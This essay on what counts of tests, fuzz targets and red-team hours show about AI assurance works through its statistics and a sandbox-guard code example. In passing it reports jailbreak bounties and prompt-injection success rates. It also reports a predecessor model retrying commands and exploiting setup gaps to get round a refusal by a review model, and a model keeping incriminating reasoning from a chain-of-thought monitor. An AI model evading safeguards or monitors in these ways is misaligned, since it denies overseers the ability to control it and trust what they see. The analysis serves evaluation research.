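# What Counts of Tests, Fuzz Targets and Red-Team Hours Tell Us About AI Assurance

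## What is being counted, and what an assurance claim needs

Assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a system meets a stated safety or reliability claim. AI developers now do much of this work in public. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a long document on how they tested it. A good part of the evidence in these cards consists of volume counts, which measure how much testing took place, such as the number of tests run, hours spent or prompts sent. Volume counts do not measure how well the testing detects faults.

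Three examples from 2026 show what these counts look like. In the June system card for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for getting past a system's safeguards, had drawn about 100,000 attempts and "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort" without "a single universal jailbreak", meaning one attack strategy that gets past the safeguards on many different harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a simulation using "more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks" (Codex is the company's coding agent). In it, the new model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, lists 17 benchmarks, 78 model reports and 8.5 million conversations from red-teaming contests.

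There is no particular reason to doubt these figures, but they don't show whether the testing was sufficient. A thousand hours may be ample for finding one kind of weakness and far too few for finding another.

### Tests, oracles and other terms

Suppose that an AI agent runs inside a restricted environment. It has a folder of its own, `/work/agent`, and should write nowhere else. A small function guards the rule:

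```
def may_write(path):
    if path.startswith("/work/agent"):
        return True
    return False
```

A test runs code like this on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A programmer might write one test that expects True for `/work/agent/notes.txt` and another that expects False for `/etc/passwd`, a system file. The oracle is whatever determines whether a result is right or wrong, in this case an assertion, which is a line that reports an error unless the answer matches. Both tests pass. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. These two tests execute all of them, so coverage is 100%.

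The function is still broken because it compares text without working out which folder the text refers to. The path `/work/agent/../../etc/passwd` starts with the right characters, but each `..` means "go up one folder", so the function returns True even though the path leads to the system file. The flaw in the code is a defect, and the wrong answer it gives for such a path is a failure. An agent that only saves notes may not trigger the failure in years of use, while an attacker who knows the trick will trigger it on the first try. Engineers therefore distinguish residual defects, which remain after testing and repair, from residual risk, the probability that further use or testing will bring out a failure not yet seen. The same defect can carry almost any amount of risk, depending on who uses the system.

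A fuzzer is a program that generates inputs, often millions of them, and a fuzz target is the small piece of code that passes them to one part of the program being tested. For `may_write`, the target would be a few lines that call the function with each generated string. Fuzzing usually relies on a crash detector as its oracle, but `may_write` does not crash on any string, so the fuzzer could generate the dangerous path, get True back and report nothing. Google's OSS-Fuzz project maintains fuzz targets for widely used open-source software, and Anthropic used about 830 of them, from 228 projects, in one of its tests of hacking ability.

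For models, the closest equivalent to a test suite is an evaluation, which is a fixed set of tasks or prompts run on a model and scored by a rule. Anthropic's elections evaluation has 300 prompts that violate its usage policy and 300 harmless ones. Without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 99.33% of the violating prompts, or all but two. An assertion rarely suffices as the oracle here because a refusal can take many forms. Anthropic's evaluation of political even-handedness instead uses a Claude model as the grader, which can also make mistakes.

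In red teaming, people or automated attackers try to make a system fail or break its rules. The attacker can read each answer and try something else. 10a Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, spent about 20 hours trying established jailbreak techniques on a ransomware task without success. Red teaming can be hard to distinguish from evaluation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that red teamers now routinely use models both to write the attacks and to decide whether they worked, which makes red teaming look a lot like a benchmark. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats it as one part of a wider programme of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and recommends pairing it with the other parts.

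### The model, its safeguards and the software around both

A count is evidence about whatever the testers tested, which can be the trained model, the safeguards that screen its traffic, or the ordinary software that runs, contains and scores it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) likewise lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures.

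Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show the difference unusually clearly because they share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, but Fable 5 adds safeguards. For hacking requests, a probe reads the model's internal activations and passes suspicious traffic to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards reached full code execution in more than half of 41 environments. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench episodes, after an average of 27 turns. The code-execution result measures what the model can do, while the 407 flags measure how well the safeguards work, and only against attacks that nobody had tried to disguise.

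OpenAI's jailbreak tests, by contrast, attack Astra without its production safeguards, and the card warns that they measure only one layer of the defence. Confusion between layers also arises in disputes after release. When a researcher produced apparent evidence of a Fable 5 bypass, Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable the separate safeguards.

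The ordinary software, which includes the `may_write` function and the code that runs evaluations, gets the least attention. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, because the earlier runs had been misconfigured. Counting the questions asked would not have revealed the problem.

Tests can also miss a fault in the software when the model being tested behaves well. OpenAI tested how models react after Auto-review, a second model that vets risky commands, refuses one. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a poorly configured setup. Astra never tried. This is good evidence about Astra's conduct in this situation, but it does not show that anyone closed the gaps, which a different model, or Astra on a different task,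 might still exploit.

### Effort, exposure, reach and detection

Published counts measure several different quantities. Effort is the hours, people and money that testers put in. Exposure is the number of inputs they tried. Reach is how much of the system those inputs touched. Detection is the share of real defects that the testing found.

The same hours of effort can expose a system to very different numbers of attempts. The Anthropic bounty works out at roughly 100 attempts an hour. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated system that ran 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, or some 2,600 an hour. That is about 25 times the bounty's rate, though a single attempt in the bounty could contain several prompts aimed at one long task. The count also depends on the unit, since the automated campaign can correctly be reported as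 68 goals, 674 attacks or 7,727 trials.

Coverage is the natural measure of reach in code. Models have no comparable list of lines, so the usual substitute is a list of topics. Anthropic's main set of harmful requests spans 16 policy areas in seven languages. This is useful to know because there is no evidence about a language that nobody tested. But a topic list can mislead in the same way as code coverage, which was complete for `may_write` despite a serious defect, because a topic counts as covered after a single prompt.

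Detection is a fraction:

detection = defects found ÷ (defects found + defects missed)

Nobody knows how many defects a campaign missed. If a campaign finds eight defects in a system that had ten, it detected 80% of them and two remain. If the system had eighty, it detected 10% and seventy-two remain. The hours, inputs and coverage could be identical in both cases.

Testers can calculate a detection rate directly only where the defects are already known, as in CyberGym, a benchmark of vulnerabilities previously found in open-source projects. Given a high-level description of each vulnerability, Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of the 1,507 targets on a single try. The figure has a proper denominator, but it does not carry over to unguided searching, which is harder without the description. Anthropic also reports that the model produced a crash in the target project 99.4% of the time, whether or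 not it was the right crash. With an oracle that accepted any crash, the model would have appeared nearly perfect, even though it missed about one target in six.

| Published figure | Quantity | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 hours of bounty work (Anthropic) | Effort | What the attackers tried, and how able they were |
| 7,727 automated trials (*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*) | Exposure | How many of the trials were really different |
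| More than 54,000 simulated tasks (OpenAI) | Exposure | How much misbehaviour the judge failed to notice |
| 16 policy areas in seven languages (Anthropic) | Reach | How hard the testing pressed within each area |
| 83.8% of 1,507 known vulnerabilities (Anthropic) | Detection | Performance on defects that nobody has found yet |

Most of the headline figures fall in the first four rows. But a safety claim is about the defects that remain after testing, and to judge it the reader needs to know roughly what share of defects the method detects. Finding no defects of a certain kind is good evidence that few remain if the method catches 90% of them, but a method that catches 2% would probably find none even if some were present.

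An attack success rate, the fraction of attacks judged to have worked, describes only the attacks that were tried. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 red teamers made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts broke a model. That percentage does not measure how many other ways to break the models went unfound.

Effort does become informative when it measures what a successful attack required. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four models reliably under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The dollar figures for the two models that broke measure how well their safeguards resist attack. The amount spent on the other two is only a measure of effort, since a reliable jailbreak would cost more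 than that.

### The form of a claim that can be judged

Readers can judge an assurance claim if it specifies the failure, the conditions of use or attack, how often the failure occurs under them, and the level of confidence. Here is an invented example: "When experts with 40 hours and normal customer access attack the released system, fewer than one in twenty will get it to complete a ransomware task; we hold this with 95% confidence." This claim might be false, but readers can tell what evidence would count against it.

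Real statements tend to supply some of these parts. Anthropic expects its hacking safeguards to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That gives the attackers and the duration. It gives no level of confidence, and it is loose about the failure, which turns out to matter a good deal. Quartz (2026) relayed the company's summary that thousands of hours of red teaming, by the UK AI Security Institute among others, had turned up no universal jailbreak. The institute's own account, printed in the system card, is that its testers had a jailbreak for single hacking questions within a few hours. About two days later they could sometimes draw out several steps of malicious action by an agent, though they could not reliably get whole long tasks. If "hold up" means that no harmful answer gets out, the safeguards failed on the first day. If it means that no universal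 jailbreak exists, they were still standing at release, with the testing unfinished. (The institute cautioned that these were interim results and that its hours do not measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models.)

OpenAI comes closer with prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan used 1,810 curated attacks to estimate that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate specifies the failure, the attack and the frequency. It also includes the number of attempts, without which the percentage would mean little. OpenAI's text gives no margin of error for the 8.5%.

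A claim about how often a model fails also needs to state which inputs the rate was measured on. OpenAI built its main set of challenging prompts around cases that its earlier models handled badly, and says that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a measured rate depends on the model, how testers try to draw out the harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. To apply a result to real use, Kaur requires a large enough sample, test inputs that represent the deployment, and some reason to think that robustness extends beyond the particular prompts tested. Adding prompts increases the sample size but does little to meet the other two requirements if the prompts all resemble each other.

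A reader with a published claim in hand can work through it in the following order, shown here on OpenAI's 54,000 tasks.

1. Name the failure. OpenAI counted flags for misaligned behaviour, and the drop of about 53% concerns flags at severity 3 or above.
2. Identify the system under test. It was Astra working in a simulation of Codex as OpenAI's own staff use it.
3. Compare the use or attack in the test with the one in the claim. OpenAI says that the results are a better guide to risk inside the company than to safety outside it.
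4. Find the oracle. The judge read the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. The same card reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it, mostly on the evidence of tests that told the model to evade monitoring. Some of the drop could therefore be misbehaviour that the judge could no longer see.
5. Decide whether the count is effort, exposure, reach or detection. The 54,000 tasks are exposure.
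6. Work out how often the failure could still occur given the result, and at what confidence, and then estimate what the testing missed. A large count can make the sampling error small without making up for a judge that overlooks half the failures.

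## How much a run without failures proves

Developers often report a clean result, meaning a test run or campaign in which nobody observed a failure. A clean result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, and the limit is easy to calculate. It does not show that the rate is zero, because a system that fails once in a thousand uses will usually pass a hundred tests.

### The upper bound and the rule of three

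Suppose that every trial has the same probability of failure, p, and that the trials are independent, so that knowing the outcome of one is no help in predicting another. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, and all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, for example, a run of 100 trials will be clean about 37% of the time. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

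(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, so the bound is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out in a medical journal in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero.

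Kaur applies the bound to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57% (about one in 174). The rule of three gives 0.58%. Small samples give much weaker bounds. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems wrongly admitted none of 20 components, but the upper bound on its error rate was still 13.9%. The researchers accepted this only because they had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand.

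The same equation gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence. Ruling out 1 failure in 100 takes 299 trials, 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Seven of the eight public evaluation suites that Kaur examined have enough items to rule out 1 in 100. None has enough to rule out 1 in 1,000, since the largest has 2,100. Raising the confidence level to 99% adds fewer trials than lowering the rate tenfold. Ruling out 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes 4,603 clean trials, about 50% more than with 95% confidence.

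The 95% describes how severe the test was, not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. That probability also depends on which rates were plausible before the test.

If one of the 520 prompts fails, the bound rises to about 0.9%. If a developer then repairs the fault, the result is a new system. The 519 passes came from the old one, so strictly the count starts again from zero.

### From one trial to many attempts

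The bound applies to a single trial, but a deployed system faces many. At a failure rate of 0.57%, a service that handled a million similar requests would fail about 5,700 times, and an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 44% chance of at least one success. A system whose failure rate is at the bound has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next n trials, so a clean run of 520 prompts doesn't rule out that a failure is very likely in the next 520.

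Where an attack takes several steps, the risk also depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters by reanalysing a 2024 evaluation. The evaluation's designers split a task into four milestones and started an AI agent ten times from a prepared state at each one. Two early Gemini models failed all forty runs. The reanalysis calculates, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. It counts every try at a milestone as one attempt.

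If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty zeros cover 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, they cover only 10. Doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk when the agent has to start over, because it needs four successes in a row. When it keeps its progress, the four successes can come in any of its attempts, so doubling the attempts multiplies the risk by about sixteen while success remains rare. Readers therefore need to know which rule applies before they can use the forty zeros to draw a conclusion about deployment.

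### When a clean result is strong evidence

An upper bound rules out high rates, but a decision about release often turns on a comparison between an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one. Kaur handles this with a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the result if the risk is elevated by its probability if the risk is acceptable. Write p_u for the elevated rate and p_s for the acceptable one. For a clean run of n trials the ratio is

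((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence, while a ratio of 1/10 means that a reader should divide their earlier odds of elevated risk by ten. In Kaur's main examples the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, because a halving is the improvement safety reports most often claim.

With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07. The safer system is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean run, so a clean run is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. The safer system is then only 1.3 times as likely to produce a clean run, because the worse system would also produce one 59% of the time.

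| Elevated rate | Clean trials to rule it out at 95% | Clean trials to shift the odds tenfold | Clean trials to shift the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The size of the shift needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts at even odds, and who thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the hundredfold shift. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could reasonably run. A clean result on that many prompts cannot halve the odds of elevated risk if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

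Suppose the run contains exactly one failure. The worse system is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt, so the failure doubles the odds of elevated risk, while the 519 passes lower them again. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the run raises the odds by a factor of 1.54, whereas a clean run would have lowered them by a factor of only 1.3. As the rates fall further, the effect of a clean run shrinks toward zero, and a run with one failure comes closer to doubling the odds.

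At failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, by contrast, the worse system should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure favours the safer system by about 7 to 1. A clean run favours it more strongly, by 14 to 1. A single failure and a clean run are equally strong evidence when the worse system's failure rate is roughly 0.7 divided by the number of trials, which for 520 prompts is about 1 in 750.

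All this is about failure rates. A run without failures, however long, cannot prove that a system is unable to produce some output, though one reproducible failure would refute that claim.

The same formula works for a red-teaming campaign, with the campaign's chances of breaking an unsafe system and an acceptable one in place of the two failure rates. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones, and it finds no failures, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, so a single campaign shifts the odds ninefold. Getting the same shift from a fixed set of prompts, with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, would take about 4,400 prompts. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, even five campaigns without a failure shift the odds less than ninefold. If it breaks 90% of both, finding no failures is no evidence either way. The strength of the evidence depends on how much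 a procedure's results differ between acceptable and unsafe systems, which an attack success rate alone does not show.

These percentages are invented to show how the formula works. To get real ones, testers would need to run the procedure on a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous capability, and on a model that is acceptably safe. Kaur notes that laboratories often build the dangerous reference model but almost never publish how often their procedure succeeds against it. The figure could also be misleading if the model under test recognises an evaluation and behaves better than usual.

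Kaur assumes that the trials are roughly independent and that the scoring rule stays fixed. The failure rates are also assumptions, because there are few published estimates for current models. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers would raise the measured failure rate and could let testing detect a rare problem. Attackers who adapt their attempts might also find rare failures faster than the formulas predict, and Kaur considers this the most important open question. Kaur claims no new mathematics, and works out what the bound that Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in 1983 implies for AI evaluations.

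### What counts as one trial

The formulas require the number of independent trials, but published reports often give a different count. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had given a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. As Kaur points out, the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and nobody outside the company can calculate the failure rate per response because the report does not give the number of harmful responses. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were bad.

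Red teaming has a similar problem, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, has carried out one trial. A second trial requires someone to start over, ideally a different person with no access to the first one's notes. Counting the messages as a hundred trials would make a run without failures look like far stronger evidence than it is.

Fixed sets of prompts fall somewhere in between. Their writers often start from a few dozen templates and produce many variants of each, and a model that handles one variant well will probably handle its siblings well too. Survey statisticians have corrected for this since the 1960s with a quantity called the design effect:

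design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. It ranges from 0, if results from the same family are no more alike than results from different families, to 1, if results within a family always match. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect.

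Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of 25 and ρ is only 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 2%, more than three times the original 0.58%. This correction is rough. For a formal bound, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows the failure rate to vary between families.

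Writing more variants helps little. With 50 prompts in each of the same families, the total doubles to 1,040 but the effective sample rises only from 153 to 176. Doubling the number of families instead would raise it to 306. The effective sample could never exceed about 210 with the original 21 or so families, however many variants the writers added. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) also argues for choosing more sources when planning an evaluation. It warns that many evaluated sets draw on only two to ten sources, and that the standard corrections tend to understate the uncertainty with so few.

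Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), researchers collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The correlation was 0.258, which made the 2,400 answers equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a correlation of about 0.9. Its design effect is around 40, leaving an effective sample of about 130. Accounting for the correlation raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points and makes three leading models with slightly different scores statistically indistinguishable.

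Repeating a single item is the extreme case, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models grade each item ten times. Even for the model with the lowest correlation between repeats, unlimited repeats of an item would have given slightly less information than two independent gradings.

None of these correlations comes from a test of jailbreaks or other rare harms, where the correlation could be quite different. A developer can't estimate it from a run without failures, because every family scores zero. The developer has to take it from an earlier run that did produce failures, or assume a cautious value.

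### Test inputs and real inputs

Even independent trials support a bound only for inputs like those in the test. Take the `may_write` function again, with its defect for paths containing `..`. Suppose a tester picks 29,956 ordinary file names at random and the function gives the right answer for all of them. The tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate on ordinary file names is below 1 in 10,000, and that conclusion is probably correct. An attacker who uses a `..` path will still succeed every time, even if the tester tightens the bound by testing another million ordinary names.

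Kaur's general argument is that some inputs may almost never appear in the test but make up nearly all of real use. A system that fails on exactly those inputs can pass any feasible number of tests and then fail almost constantly in use. Estimating the failure rate in use from the test therefore requires an assumption that links the two. For instance, if no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, and a bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. No such multiplier exists for attackers, because they look for whatever the test left out.

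Kaur measured the gap between test prompts and real ones by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Some difference is to be expected, because most of the real queries were ordinary ones, not attacks. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

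A developer can narrow the gap by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to predict how often models would misbehave after release. These conversations represent ordinary use much better than invented prompts do. However, apart from a separate experiment on agents, the researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside developers' software and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. People planning an attack may well be more common in some of the excluded traffic. They can also change their methods once a new model is out.

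Tests of agents need a linking assumption too. The calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues holds only if an agent that reaches a milestone by itself is no more likely to succeed at the next step than one that testers placed there. They call this the transport assumption and stress that the evaluation does not test it. The assumption is open to some doubt because an earlier study found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

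### The limits on proving very high reliability

Aircraft and nuclear engineers met these problems long before AI developers. A standard requirement for critical systems in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

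Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing alone would take to demonstrate that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. That is one failure in about 10 billion hours, so a single unit would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running in parallel, the average wait would still be 114 years. By the rule of three, a test without failures would have to run about three times as long to support the claim with 95% confidence.

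Littlewood and Strigini also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows so much, they say, because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

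The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the majority decides. If the versions fail independently, two should fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more simultaneous failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently, because some inputs are hard for everyone. For the same reason, it is unsafe to multiply the miss rates of a model's own refusals and a separate filter, since a cleverly disguised request may get past both.

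Test time is less of an obstacle for systems that receive few inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, if a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. But someone still has to determine whether each output was correct. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt had shifted to whether the test software and the oracle could be trusted. Much AI testing is now in that position, since it runs millions of automated trials and uses a model to judge the results.

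The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini also calculates what a clean run implies about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ clean hours, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For an observer with no other knowledge, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. An even chance of a billion more clean hours requires a billion already observed. A developer's good record adds limited assurance. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the corresponding formula for the same observer gives (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about a 92% chance that the next one will also succeed.

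One practical response is to avoid relying on such high reliability. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that this or any other number is a universal limit. How much reliability anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

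### Starting from evidence gathered before the test

These figures are daunting partly because they are based on the test alone. Engineers usually know something about a system beforehand, from its design, formal verification or experience with similar products. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test results. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. When the test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the choice of prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that even priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions.

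In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one belief that the evidence can justify, such as "we are 90% confident that the system meets its design goal", and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, the rule of three requires about 275 million miles without a fatality.

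Suppose instead that engineers are 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. The least favourable assumption is that the other 10% falls on a car barely worse than a human driver, since that kind of unsafe car takes the most testing to detect. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds need to improve by a factor of only 2.1, which takes 69 million failure-free miles. With just 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, considerably more than the classical method requires.

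The saving is therefore justified only if the initial 90% confidence is. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on the track record of similar systems that went through similar verification, and on simple safety mechanisms that do not use machine learning. For an AI agent, a small program that restricts file access might qualify, because engineers can examine and perhaps prove its behaviour. It is much harder to see what would justify 90% confidence in advance that a skilled attacker will almost never succeed against a language model.

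The calculation also assumes independent miles, unchanging conditions and a constant failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt that successive runs are independent. Even with unlimited testing, this form of prior cannot support a claim stronger than the design goal. Failures also greatly increase the testing required. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a single fatality raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

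Some statisticians object to building in pessimism at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when used in a later calculation. Zhao and colleagues agree that this can happen, because a prior that is the worst case for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below some bound, can be too optimistic for another, such as the average failure rate. They therefore work out the worst case separately for each question.

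Updates add another difficulty, and AI developers update their systems constantly. Suppose the first version of the car has completed its 69 million clean miles, and the company replaces it with a second. If the engineers are certain the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did, because the strong prior confidence applied only to the original design.

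*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how a company can spread the burden by deploying a system in stages and expanding only as safe operation accumulates. Changes between stages still complicate this approach. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests count towards a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. It says that relying on data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because engineers cannot explain the models' behaviour well enough to know what has carried over to the new version.

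## Judging a test suite by its size and coverage

The rule of three applies only to independent trials that resemble real use. Ordinary software tests rarely qualify, because programmers choose the inputs by hand and run the same ones after every change. A suite of 2,000 passing tests therefore does not show that a program fails less than once in 667 uses. Developers usually judge a suite by its number of tests and its code coverage. Researchers have compared both figures with the defects that suites catch or miss, and their results depend a good deal on which suites they compare.

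### Running code without checking it

Here is a test for `may_write`, the function that is supposed to keep an AI agent inside its own folder:

```
def test_may_write():
    may_write("/work/agent/notes.txt")
    may_write("/etc/passwd")
```

The test executes every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%. But it contains no assertion, so it can fail only if the function crashes. If a programmer swapped True and False, the agent could write anywhere except its own folder, and the test would still pass. A coverage tool records which lines ran, not whether anything checked the results.

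Few test suites consist entirely of tests that only confirm a program doesn't crash. But Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, note that some real tests do no more than this, while others use a set of complex assertions. They also point out that the number of tests is a poor measure of how much a suite tests. A developer can merge a whole suite into one test, or split it into hundreds, without changing what it checks.

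A count of tests can include tests that did not run. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate (an automatic check that software must pass before release) that gave a pass based on checks it never ran. The paper lists nine cases in which a weak result was mistaken for a stronger one. In seven, a single query, command or comparison would have caught the mistake.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether tests notice when the code is wrong. It works as follows.

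1. Confirm that the suite passes on the original program.
2. Have a tool make many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a different constant. Each copy is a mutant.
3. Run the suite on every mutant. If any test fails, the suite has "killed" that mutant. If all the tests pass, the mutant survives.
4. Set aside mutants that behave exactly like the original, since no test could kill them.
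5. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number that a test could have killed. The result is the mutation score.

The table shows the results of running three test suites for `may_write` against five mutants. The first suite is the test above, which has no assertions. The second has the two original tests, which make the same calls and check the answers. The third has those two tests and one more, which expects False for `/work/other/notes.txt`.

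| Change to `may_write` | No assertions | Two tests with assertions | Three tests with assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the condition | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Return False in place of True | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Return True in place of False | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Look for the folder name at the end of the path | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Shorten `/work/agent` to `/work` | Survives | Survives | Killed |
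| **Mutation score** | **0%** | **80%** | **100%** |

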